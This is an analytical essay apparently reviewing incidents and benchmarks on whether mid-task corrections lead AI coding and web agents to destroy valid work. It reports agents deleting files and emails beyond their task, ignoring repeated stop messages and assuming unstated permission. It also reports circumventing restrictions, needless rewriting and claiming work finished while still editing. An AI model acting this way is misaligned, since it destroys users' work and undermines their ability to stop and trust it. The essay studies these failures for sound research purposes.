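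In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. It deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. He later recovered them from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Baude wrote that this happened while he was at lunch, according to the Russian news report *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude* (Карпенко, 2026). If he was away from the keyboard, an interruption probably didn't trigger the deletion, although an earlier message in the session could have contributed.

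None of the four is a documented case of a correction leading an agent to destroy valid work. In three of them, the agent reportedly mistook which files a path or variable referred to. An agent can make that mistake during any task that involves deleting or moving files.

Corrections could still matter because an agent told to abandon an approach often has something to clean up, and each clean-up is another chance to delete the wrong folder. If corrections lead agents to run more deletion commands, they will also lead to more accidents, even if no single command is more careless than before. Baumann and colleagues' logs contain the shell commands, so someone could help test this by comparing the number of deletions in the turns after pushback with the number in other turns. A difference would not by itself prove that pushback caused the extra deletions, but a clear absence of one would be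 evidence against that explanation.

### How far to trust reports from users

An incident can be widely reported without being well established. SC Media UK took the 48,000 files from TechRadar, which relied on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. The OECD's list of AI incidents includes *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), but the entry's summary is AI-generated and draws on press coverage. The GPT-5.6 cases are better established because OpenAI investigated and confirmed that such deletions occur. The company also had a reason to play them down. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) repeats Sottiaux's unquantified statement that they happen "extremely rarely".

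Users' own accounts vary in how much others can check. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user's report on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the date, the app, the model (GPT-5.4) and the permission setting, which was again full access. The user describes losing files from the desktop and several other folders outside the project, "without any prior command, warning, or user action". Taken literally, this rules out a correction. But only the session log could confirm that, because someone who has just found an empty desktop may not remember every message in a long session, and an agent can still be working on an earlier instruction.

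The agent's own account is even weaker evidence. After Baude's files disappeared, Claude told him, "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness". Such apologies respond to an angry message, and the experiments with false complaints showed that agents will also accept blame for correct work. In the December 2025 case, Claude pointed to a specific command in the log, which a reader can check without relying on Claude's judgement.

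People tend to post about catastrophes. Few would write to a forum because an agent had needlessly rewritten 140 lines that still worked, or because a correction had gone well. Public incident reports therefore overrepresent permanent loss and can't be used to estimate how often corrections lead to it.

The same caution applies to posts on public issue trackers that describe an agent responding to "undo" or "revert" by resetting a whole folder. Such a post could be strong evidence for the third premise if it included the user's exact words, the commands the agent ran, and a record of which files had uncommitted changes beforehand. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether the reset destroyed work the user hadn't asked to discard. Even with all three, people could disagree about how much a bare "undo that" was meant to cover. Laboratory tests avoid this problem by fixing in advance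 which changes the agent should reverse.

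## Agents that carry on with the old instruction

A correction can lead an agent to destroy good work only if the agent acts on it. This is the second of the five premises, and it often doesn't hold. In experiments that deliver a message partway through a task, some agents finish the task as originally described, and others keep using information that the message has made obsolete. The clearest measurements come from web tasks and maths problems, using models that have since been superseded. Tests of later coding agents suggest the same failure but measure it less directly.

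### Interrupting a web agent

Zou and colleagues built the InterruptBench benchmark from 165 web tasks that people had already checked. The agent works on a forum, a code-hosting site, an online shop, the software that manages a shop's catalogue, or a map. For each task, a language model wrote a flawed opening request and a follow-up message that fixes it by adding, revising or retracting something. The researchers reviewed every message to make sure the agent needed it.

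The researchers first let the agent complete a run on the flawed request alone. They then replay the first 60% of that run's actions, insert the message and let the agent continue. They score both runs against what the user finally wanted and compare the results.

To show how quickly agents use the message, they plot a success curve, SR(k):

*SR(k) = runs that succeed within k actions of the message ÷ all runs*

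A run that succeeds four actions after the message counts towards SR(4) and every later point on the curve. The curves climbed steeply for about ten actions and then levelled off. After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in about 50% of tasks by the tenth action and 55% by the thirtieth, so an agent that used the message successfully usually did so within ten actions.

The table shows final success rates for all six models, calculated from the study's counts. The figures in brackets are for the runs that never received the message.

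| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Revisions are the best test of the second premise. The opening request contains a mistake, so an agent that carries on with it almost never succeeds, and in nearly every successful run the agent must have changed course. Opus 4.5 changed course in at least half of its revision runs. Retractions are a weaker test because Opus 4.5 met the final request in 30% of those tasks without ever receiving the retraction, so the withdrawn detail must often have made no difference to the answer.

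The failures are harder to interpret, because an agent can fail either by ignoring the message or because the task was too hard for it anyway. To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed runs in which the agent had the correct request from the start, but their only baseline is the run on the flawed request. So the table doesn't show that Opus 4.5 ignored nearly half of its corrections.

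### When an interruption turns success into failure

Zou and colleagues also sorted each pair of runs by whether the agent succeeded without the message and whether it succeeded with it. This table shows the totals across the six models, with 990 pairs for each kind of message.

| Without the message | With the message | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Succeeded | 271 | 311 | 181 |
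| Succeeded | Succeeded | 85 | 22 | 158 |
| Succeeded | Failed | 20 | 5 | 45 |
| Failed | Failed | 614 | 652 | 606 |

Interruptions rarely turned a success into a failure. For each model, this happened one to five times with additions, at most twice with revisions, and five to ten times with retractions. These counts are low partly because few runs could succeed without the interrupting message. Of the 335 pairs in which the agent succeeded without the message, 70 failed with it, or about one in five, though chance may explain some of these failures.

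When both runs succeeded, the agent seldom seems to have started over. With additions, all six models averaged between 0.6 and 3.9 fewer actions in the interrupted run. An agent that discarded 60% of a run and started over would normally need more actions. Zou and colleagues conclude that successful adaptation often reuses earlier progress. This is evidence against the complaint that corrected agents rebuild everything, at least for web tasks in which the earlier steps are still useful.

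In the four addition tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without an interrupting message but failed with one, the interrupted runs took an average of nearly 22 extra actions. An agent that fails to take in a correction may therefore take many more actions before it gives up, and those actions could change things on a live website.

The effect of timing is less clear. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and 57% when it came at 80%, while Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47% to 42%. Zou and colleagues suggest that larger models repair a half-finished run well, while smaller ones struggle to. But the published figures for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical at three of the four positions, which looks like a copying error. The claim about smaller models therefore needs checking.

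In another test, the agent received up to three messages, each supplying something it needed. Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 42% with all three. DeepSeek's fell by one task out of 165 between the second message and the third. The researchers treat this as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but a difference of one task is too small to support that.

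### The old starting point

One of the map tasks shows how an agent can receive a correction and still produce the old answer. The user wants to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The agent opens the directions page, enters a starting point downtown and clicks "Go". The user then adds that the trip should start at Randyland, an art museum elsewhere in the city.

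In the failed run, the downtown starting point stayed in the form. The site kept showing the routes it had already calculated, and the agent reported the difference between their times. In the successful run, the agent replaced the starting point and had the site recalculate both routes before answering.

Similarly, an agent working on the order service might reply that it will keep the existing API, then restore the plain list in the code but leave the documentation describing the wrapped one. Anyone testing the second premise therefore has to inspect the work as well as the agent's reply.

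The map task also doesn't quite fit the benchmark's rule that interruptions leave earlier progress valid, because a new starting point makes the calculated routes wrong. Little is lost, because the site can produce new routes in seconds. Messages in the benchmark seldom give the agent a reason to discard anything substantial, so the results can't show how much an agent would discard if it had a reason to.

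The scoring also leaves out side effects. A run succeeds if the final answer, page address or state of the site passes the task's check, so an agent that posted to the forum under the old request and then completed the corrected one might still pass. Newer models have replaced all six that the researchers tested, so the percentages are a poor guide to agents in use in late 2026.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

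Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a correction can arrive in the middle of it. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, stopped models between 10% and 90% of the way through this reasoning, inserted new text and had them continue. Their main tests used maths and programming problems and three models whose trained parameters anyone can download. They found three characteristic failures, each following a different kind of interruption.

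When the inserted text ended the reasoning and called for an answer, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which the researchers call reasoning leakage. The model had technically followed the instruction, but the user would still have to wait for it to finish reasoning. Leakage made answers to harder problems up to ten times longer than usual, and in programming tasks the reasoning sometimes continued in the comments of the finished code.

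When asked to hurry, some models stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which the researchers call panic. They counted a run as panic if the model stopped reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining text allowance. On competition maths problems, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B did this in 30.5% of runs when the request came 30% of the way through, but in only 4.6% when it came 90% of the way through.

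Self-doubt is the failure most relevant to mid-task corrections, because it follows a change to the problem itself. In one programming problem, a jury could award each band a score from 0 to *y*, and the update changed the range to 1 to *y*. The model quoted the update, reread the original wording, found that the two conflicted and became unsure which was right. Models in this state often continued with the old problem, even though their instructions told them to expect updates. In tests that interrupted models 30% of the way through, self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after an update. Updates that came late in the reasoning reduced accuracy by as much as 60%.

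The researchers prevented much of this by adding a short passage after the update, written as if by the model, confirming that the update came from the user. This removed the loss of accuracy on the two easier sets of maths problems and reduced it on competition maths and programming. So the models could often solve the revised problem once they accepted the revision.

That remedy also suggests that the problem is smaller in ordinary products than the main figures indicate. The researchers inserted the update into the model's own reasoning, where its source may be unclear, whereas a harness normally delivers a correction as a message from the user. When they sent the update as a user message, the models did better than when it was inserted into their reasoning without the confirming passage. GPT-OSS-20B also showed very little self-doubt in any version of the test, so not all reasoning models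 fail this way.

None of these models had tools or files to edit, so their wrong answers couldn't destroy anything. The companies behind most leading models don't let outsiders edit a model's reasoning while it is running, so Wu, Miroyan and colleagues could only imitate the test on GPT-5.4-Mini by having it write its reasoning as part of its answer. All three failures appeared, though the researchers warn that this was not a faithful test of how the model normally reasons.

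Self-doubt offers one explanation for why an agent might carry on after receiving a correction. Because the original request stays in the context, the model has two conflicting instructions and can follow the wrong one. The experiments with false complaints showed the opposite tendency, to comply too readily.

### Coding agents and simulated users

Users of other agents also complain about ignored instructions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users have reported. Agents broke an explicit instruction in 13.0% of the reports and departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, in 11.5%. Only 0.5% describe a failure to adapt when circumstances changed. An ignored correction could fall into any of the three groups, so these figures don't measure how common ignored corrections are.

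Some corrections only repeat the original instruction. In one session that Baumann and colleagues describe, a user asked the agent to edit a project's introductory document, the README file. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted it and resent the request word for word.

Researchers have built simulated users, language models that play the part of a developer, to study corrections under controlled conditions. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) turns 75 difficult coding tasks into conversations with a simulated user modelled on SWE-chat's "expert nitpicker". The simulated user opens with a vague request, inspects the agent's code after each round of work, and raises one problem at a time until it has given all the requirements.

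The strongest models did about half as well in conversation as they did with the full instructions at the start. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 50.7% to 26.7%, and GPT 5.5's fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, although both took more than three times as many steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started much lower and lost only 2.5 percentage points.

The researchers then used GPT 5.5 to label the causes of failure in 287 runs. About a third of the labels were forgotten requirements, things the user had asked for in an earlier message that the agent never built. In one run, the user wanted a program to notify its components whenever it cancelled one of them. Later the user asked for a way to promote one component over another, with the same notification for the component that lost its place. The agent added the promotion but left out the notification.

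Another third of the labels were ordinary programming mistakes. Regressions, in which a new requirement led the agent to break something that had worked, are the failures closest to the complaint about lost work. They probably made up less than a tenth of the labels, judging by the share left over from the other categories. In the researchers' example, an agent added a fallback rule to a program at the user's request, then lost the rule while revising related code. Agents in this benchmark failed to carry out what the user had said far more often than they broke finished work in response to it.

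These results appear to contradict those of Feng and colleagues, whose agents did better when requirements arrived in stages. A likely reason is that the simulated user in SWE-INTERACT raises most requirements only after noticing that the code doesn't meet them, and never raises some of them. About 12% of the failure labels were for requirements that the agent never received, so the simulated user, not the agent, caused that part of the loss.

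Raghavendra and colleagues also measured how much code the agents reworked. They added up all the lines an agent had added or deleted over the session, then compared the total with the size of the final change:

*churn overhead = (lines changed in all revisions − lines changed in the final result) ÷ lines changed in the final result*

If an agent writes 100 lines and later replaces 20 of them, it has changed 140 lines (the original 100, plus 20 deletions and 20 additions) to produce a final change of 100, so its overhead is 40%. Opus 4.8 had by far the lowest overhead, but the measure doesn't distinguish work an agent had to discard from work it discarded unnecessarily.

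The agents in SWE-INTERACT received messages only after finishing a round of work. *SWE-Touch* makes small, deliberately wrong edits while the agent is still working, each with a message that attributes the edit to the user. The edits reduced success rates by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 each lost less than two points, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. The benchmark tests whether agents notice the bad edits and work around them, not whether they obey corrections. The results suggest that the best of these models can cope with a single small surprise. Their much larger losses in SWE-INTERACT may come from having to keep track of many requirements over a long conversation.

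### Replaying a session from the moment of correction

Two benchmarks built from recorded sessions already supply some of what a matched test of corrections needs.

In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned 109 recorded sessions into tasks that other agents can attempt. After each turn, a simulated user based on the original one either sends a message or chooses a "no-op", which tells the agent to continue without new information. The researchers counted the corrections each agent needed, treating a mild hint as a fifth of a correction. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of runs and needed 1.38 corrections per task, while MiniMax-2.7 succeeded in 40% and needed 2.17.

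Of the seven models, those that succeeded more often needed fewer corrections. This doesn't show that corrections cause failure, because an agent that is doing badly gives the user more to correct. It also doesn't show which agents respond well to correction, because an agent might receive few corrections either because it obeyed the first one or because it never needed any.

A recorded message may also make no sense to a different agent, for example if the original user objected to an early commit and the new agent hasn't committed anything. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) deal with this by working out what the user wanted, what they would accept and what prompted each request. The simulated user then replies to what the new agent has done.

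To test the method, they replayed 89 sessions with one agent told to avoid the actions that the original user had objected to and another told to repeat them. The agent told to avoid them scored higher in 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half. The score combines success with the number of messages the user had to send. With the simulated user from SWE-Together, the figure was 55.6%, which could be chance. That user often had no scripted message that fitted the new situation, and accepted the agent's work or told it to carry on.

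Kim and colleagues used their method to compare newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, but the combined score doesn't isolate how each model responds to a correction. *SWE-DIVE* (2026), which also bases its simulated user on SWE-chat, aims to compare how agents respond to different kinds of user behaviour.

SWE-Together and SWE-WhatIf both start each replay at the beginning of the session. By the time the simulated user objects, the new agent may have written quite different code from the recorded agent, or there may be no work that could be lost. Researchers could avoid this by restoring the conversation and files to the point where the real user objected, then continuing once with the correction and once without it. Huang and colleagues have shown that this kind of branching works for coding tasks. Baumann and colleagues' method of replaying logged edits could rebuild many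 of the files, though it would miss changes made by shell commands.

The version without the correction should depend on whether the agent was still working when the user stepped in. If it was, the researchers can let it continue undisturbed. If it had already finished its turn, it would do nothing without a message, so that version could not lose any work. In that case, the "no-op" from SWE-Together would be a fairer comparison, because it sets the agent working again without criticising what it has done. If the researchers repeated each continuation many times and recorded which valid lines survived, these replays could supply the comparison that the fourth premise lacks.

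### When the user says stop

An agent that ignores a correction can do damage. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that was deleting her email. She was running it on a Mac mini and sending it messages from her phone. The agent had done well on a small practice inbox, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok on Her*. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox and, according to Tom's Hardware, told it "don't action until I tell you to".

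The agent began moving messages to the trash in bulk. Willison describes a screenshot of one command, labelled "Nuclear option", that targets everything before a certain date that wasn't on a list to keep. Yue asked the agent what it was doing and then told it to stop. HackerNoon quotes three such messages, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW", while Tom's Hardware counts two. None of them stopped the agent. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes. She had to run to the computer and shut down the processes by hand.

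Yue's posts and screenshots are strong evidence that the agent kept deleting emails after she told it to stop. The extent of the damage is less certain. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete them. The commands moved messages to the trash, so Yue may have been able to restore some.

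The agent disregarded two instructions, possibly for different reasons. Yue believed that the large inbox had filled the agent's context and that the harness's summary of earlier material had dropped her instruction to wait. That would explain why the agent started deleting, but it doesn't readily explain why it continued, because she sent the stop messages while the deletions were under way.

Those messages may not have reached the model in time, since some harnesses hold a message until the agent's turn is over. If OpenClaw was holding Yue's messages, the model could not see her corrections while it was working, and better training would not have helped. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes the agent later admitting that it had violated her instruction, but such an apology is weak evidence of what the model could see at the time.

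Agents also break instructions that are still in their context. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent that was told not to modify sensitive system files and later wrote and ran a script that deleted one.

As with any ignored correction, comparing Yue's case with one in which she sent nothing would show no extra loss. A more useful comparison is with an agent that obeys:

*cost of an ignored stop = work lost after the message − work that would still have been lost if the agent had stopped*

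Suppose an agent is trashing 100 emails a minute. After one minute the user tells it to stop, but it keeps going until the user shuts it down three minutes later. If an obedient agent would have finished its current batch of 20 and then stopped, this one trashed 280 more emails than it should have. That number is the same whether the model disregarded the message or the harness never delivered it, but the remedies differ. Better training might help with a model that disregards messages. A stop button that makes the harness end the agent's processes would work in either case, because it doesn't depend on the model reading anything.

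## Why an agent may change more than the correction asks

The third premise is that when an agent changes course, it discards more than the correction invalidates. The experiments with false complaints showed that this can happen. The cause matters for prevention, because a user can reword a vague message but can't repair a fragile editing tool or a summary that left out an instruction.

Researchers and developers have proposed several explanations. Almost none of the evidence comes from valid corrections made partway through a task, so we have to infer how it applies to them, and some of these inferences are much less direct than others.

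### Complying when no change is needed

Language models tend to agree with users and to abandon correct answers when users object, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A coding agent can show the same tendency by treating a message that suggests dissatisfaction as a sign that the code must change. If the message doesn't say what to change, the agent has to choose.

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. The 60 Java programs it used were already in good order. Fifty were textbook algorithms of 13 to 229 lines each, and ten were highly graded student coursework of roughly 1,400 to 2,100 lines each. Five models worked on each program for ten turns, for a total of 3,000 turns. On every turn, a simulated user asked for more refactoring without saying what to change or why. An agent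 with good judgment would tidy the code at most once and then decline further requests.

The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 turns, about 15%. Measures of code quality improved sharply after the first turn and then barely changed, but the agents kept editing. The table gives averages for the textbook algorithms.

| Model | First turn without an edit | Lines changed before that turn, as a multiple of the original program | Elements the agent added and later removed |
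|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 3 | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 5 | 8.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 10 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | about 10 | 20.5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (never stopped) | 31.0 | 13.0 |

GPT-5.4's 31-fold rewriting is less destructive than it sounds, because the total includes added lines as well as deleted and edited ones over ten turns. Every model added far more than it removed. On the larger coursework programs, the totals were 0.47 to 0.88 times the original. The last column better reflects the complaint about lost work because it counts methods and classes that the agent wrote and later removed, although the published formula appears to count a renamed method as removed.

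Agents often resumed editing after deciding to stop. Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on the algorithms, but its edits in later turns totaled 6.7 times the original program's length. Agents also edited code in the same turn as they declared that it needed no more work. On the coursework, Opus 4.8 did this in 71.7% of the turns in which it made such a declaration. Jiang and colleagues found the declarations with a keyword search. When they checked the search, they counted a match as an error if the agent had edited the code in that turn, but the 71.7% consists of exactly such turns. In some of them, the agent may not have declared the code finished at all.

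The agents' changes may be a reasonable response to the request, since refactoring has no natural end and a user who asks for it ten times presumably wants something changed. The researchers describe this simulated user as a worst case. Agents changed even more code when a simulated expert gave them concrete directions, but an expert who keeps giving new directions is also asking for more changes. The researchers didn't check whether the programs still worked afterwards.

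The study does establish that agents seldom treat a request for change as unwarranted. This is most relevant to vague messages such as "this still isn't right", which, unlike "Keep the existing API", don't identify what is wrong. If over-compliance explains needless loss after corrections, agents should lose more valid work after a vague correction than after a precise one sent from the same saved point, but nobody has published that comparison.

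### Oversized repairs

Models also change too much when nobody is pressing them. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short Python functions that worked and put one or two small bugs in each. They therefore knew the smallest possible repair, which never touched more than two lines. They asked models to fix the functions and measured how far each successful repair went beyond the minimum:

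*excess edit = distance from the faulty code to the model's version − distance from the faulty code to the smallest repair*

The distance between two versions is the number of words and symbols that have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The average excess was 0.195, so the models changed roughly a fifth of a function more than the bug required. In one case that needed a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding checks and conversions that none of the tests required. Difficulty doesn't seem to be the reason, because the models made their largest unnecessary changes when fixing mistakes in the limits of a list slice, which they repaired more reliably than the other bugs most prone to over-editing.

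When the researchers asked the models to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess fell to 0.131. The share of functions that passed their tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, so preserving more code didn't make the models worse at fixing it.

A larger repair can still be legitimate. In an audit of 100 of the largest repairs, the researchers judged that 82.3% of the clear cases contained unnecessary edits and that the rest were valid alternatives. These proportions may not apply to agents working in large projects, because the functions averaged about ten lines and such agents usually edit a file piece by piece.

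These results weaken the case that over-compliance is the whole explanation, since an ordinary first request to fix a bug can also lead to needless changes. A developer who reports mid-task that December orders are missing is making the same kind of request. If the agent then changes more than the repair requires, the correction has led to extra loss, because the agent would not have attempted the repair without it. But the agent may be no more careless than it would be with a new task.

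### Making existing code match an instruction

An agent sometimes has two conflicting accounts of how a project should work. It may follow the one with more authority, then go back and change finished code to match it.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, created this conflict in 40 small Python projects. Each had an outdated instruction file, a list of conventions that the harness gives the model at the start of every session. For example, the file might specify `print` for status messages when all the existing code used a logging system. Xu and Wu asked Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, to add a feature to each project, without mentioning conventions.

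In their new code, both agents followed the file in about 90% of the choices they had to make. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs and left the existing code essentially unchanged. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs, and in 20 it rewrote existing code to match the file. Those 20 runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. When Xu and Wu restored the project's original tests and ran them, the tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, the agent had replaced a fixed list of named values with plain text constants, and the tests could no longer load the list.

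The researchers then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, instructing the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. With that sentence, neither agent rewrote existing code, and every run passed its tests.

Xu and Wu trace the problem to how the information reaches the model. The harness delivers the instruction file in a user message, while existing code arrives as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. As a side effect, models give an outdated instruction more authority than the working code it used to describe.

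This experiment tests the effect of a standing file. The feature request was the only message, so neither agent was corrected mid-task. Extending the explanation to corrections is conjecture, but it is plausible because a correction also reaches the model as a user message and is newer than the rest of the conversation. For example, if the developer of the order service looked at the date filter and typed, "Dates should be in UTC," the agent might take that as a rule for the whole service and convert dates in invoices and delivery notices that were already right.

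The difference in authority explains why agents followed the file, but not why only one of them rewrote old code. Both harnesses present the file as an instruction, and Claude Code does so more emphatically. That difference between the agents must come from the model or the harness, but the experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate them. A run also counted as a rewrite only if it removed at least 20 existing lines, so smaller rewrites by either agent would not be counted.

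Given what the agent knew, the rewriting also may not have been a mistake. A new employee who read the same file might reasonably update old code to match it. The rewriting was wrong because the researchers had decided that the file was out of date, but in a real project the file could reflect the team's latest decision. Even so, the request was only for a feature, and Claude Code added it without converting the whole project.

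"Keep the existing API" gives priority to existing code, as did the sentence that solved the problem. But by the time the developer sends it, the files already contain the agent's new reply format, so the agent has to work out that "existing" means the version it just replaced.

### Deleting a file in order to rewrite it

Some losses may come from the way an agent edits files. Codex normally changes a file by sending a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add, along with some surrounding lines. If the patch is faulty or the surrounding lines it lists don't match the file, the edit fails and the harness prompts the model to try again.

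In October 2025, OpenAI's Codex team investigated user complaints that Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes some reports in which the model responded to a failed patch by deleting the file and creating it again. This gives the right result if both steps finish, but Tibo warns that it can cause trouble if someone interrupts the agent or the second patch also fails.

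An interruption between the two steps loses the file in this way:

1. The patch fails, and the model asks the harness to delete the file.
2. The harness deletes it from the disk immediately.
3. The user presses stop before the model has sent the new contents.
4. The turn ends, and nothing creates the replacement.

The model may not have written the replacement yet. Uncommitted edits in the old file may also be lost, unless the model's context holds an up-to-date copy.

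In this situation a correction can directly cause a loss. If the user had waited a few more seconds, the file would have been restored, so the fourth premise holds too. The wording makes no difference, since a polite clarification that cancels the turn would have the same effect as "Stop". A steering message would be less dangerous, because it leaves the turn running.

Work could also disappear without an interruption, although no experiment has tested this. The developer's rewording of an error message might make the agent's patch fail, because the file no longer matches the copy in the model's context. If the agent then re-created the file from that copy, the old wording would return. Zhu and colleagues had models "fix and complete" a whole function, and the results suggest that models often make unrequested changes when they rewrite code in full.

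The evidence shows that delete-and-recreate editing has happened, but not how often. Tibo describes faulty patches as rare and gives no count of the deletions that followed them. The reports came from Codex users around the time of GPT-5-Codex, which much newer models have replaced. The team planned to train later models not to edit this way and to restrict risky sequences of edits in the meantime. Researchers could check session logs to see whether current agents still do it, because a deletion with no later creation of the same file would be easy to find.

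### Treating silence as permission

A user rarely lists everything an agent must leave alone. When the agent meets something the instructions don't cover, it can ask, leave it alone, or assume it may go ahead. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that misaligned behaviour in coding work generally comes partly from overeagerness to finish the task and partly from "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited".

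In one of the card's examples, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server), named 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the programs running on them and removed working copies of projects. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost. The agent stopped when the user objected, which is the opposite of what we would expect if corrections made agents more destructive.

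To estimate how often this happens, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue the same set of its employees' coding sessions. An automated monitor then graded the severity of the final turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low.

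The longest bar in the card's chart of these rates is 0.00251, or about one in 400, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Transformer presents this as the rate of all objectionable behaviour, but thezvi's commentary on the card, *GPT-5.6*, identifies it as the rate at which the model circumvented restrictions. Destructive actions have a shorter bar, so their rate is lower. Both commentaries give the rate per task, whereas the monitor graded one turn from each continued session.

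The card is weaker evidence about the cause than about the behaviour. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from persistence, because the model keeps trying for longer at its highest reasoning settings. Instructions that stress persistence can strengthen the effect. A persistent agent could delete machine 5 regardless of what it assumed about permission. The continued sessions also weren't fully realistic, because another model simulated the tool results, and the card has no separate rate for turns that follow a correction.

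A controlled experiment supports the permission explanation more directly. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 harmless tasks that gave an agent opportunities to overstep. In one, the user asks it to tidy a folder that contains some junk and the only copy of a live service's passwords. The tasks came in two versions, identical except that one included a passage stating what the agent was allowed to do. In a paired test with Claude Code, removing that passage raised the share of runs with unauthorised actions from 0% to 17.1%. The published significance test makes chance an unlikely explanation for the increase, so the missing passage probably caused it.

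The harness made an even larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, a harness that prompts the user before continuing, and in up to 27.7% in one of the more permissive harnesses. When an agent deletes too much, the cause may therefore be its permission settings as well as the model's judgement.

These rates are much higher than we should expect in everyday work, because Qu and colleagues kept only tasks on which a careless agent would do worse than a cautious one. The same applies to *SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark that searches for situations likely to provoke the behaviour and found it in 19.51% of runs. Neither benchmark sends the agent a correction, but corrections tend to be short, and few specify what the agent may change. If a user writes "that's the wrong approach, clean it up", the agent has to infer the limits, much as it did when the researchers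 removed the passage.

The problem may also be shrinking. In a later safety overview, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in browsing and workplace tests.

### Losing instructions and reasons in a summary

When the context fills up, a harness summarises older material, a process developers call compaction. As a result, the agent may lack the information it needs to apply a later correction narrowly.

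The timing makes some loss hard to avoid. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the harness finishes the summary before the next request arrives, so it can't choose what to keep based on that request. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so they can lose more details but can't restore any. In the order service, a summary might record that the date filter works and that replies now have a wrapper, but omit the original reply format. That format becomes important only when the developer types "Keep the existing API", and the agent would then have to recover it from Git or the tests, or guess.

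Harnesses do ask for the right things. The Codex prompt, which *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces, calls for progress, key decisions, constraints, user preferences and next steps. It also asks the model to be concise, and some instructions don't survive. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 recorded sessions from SWE-chat and extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a summary. The next summary left out 19% of them, but the rate varied greatly by type:

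| Type of instruction | Example | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | "Let customers filter by date." | 6.2% |
| How to work | "Run the tests after every change." | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | "Don't touch the database." | 36.8% |

The examples here are invented. The pattern hurts users who correct an agent, because instructions that limit how much the agent may change are the most likely to disappear.

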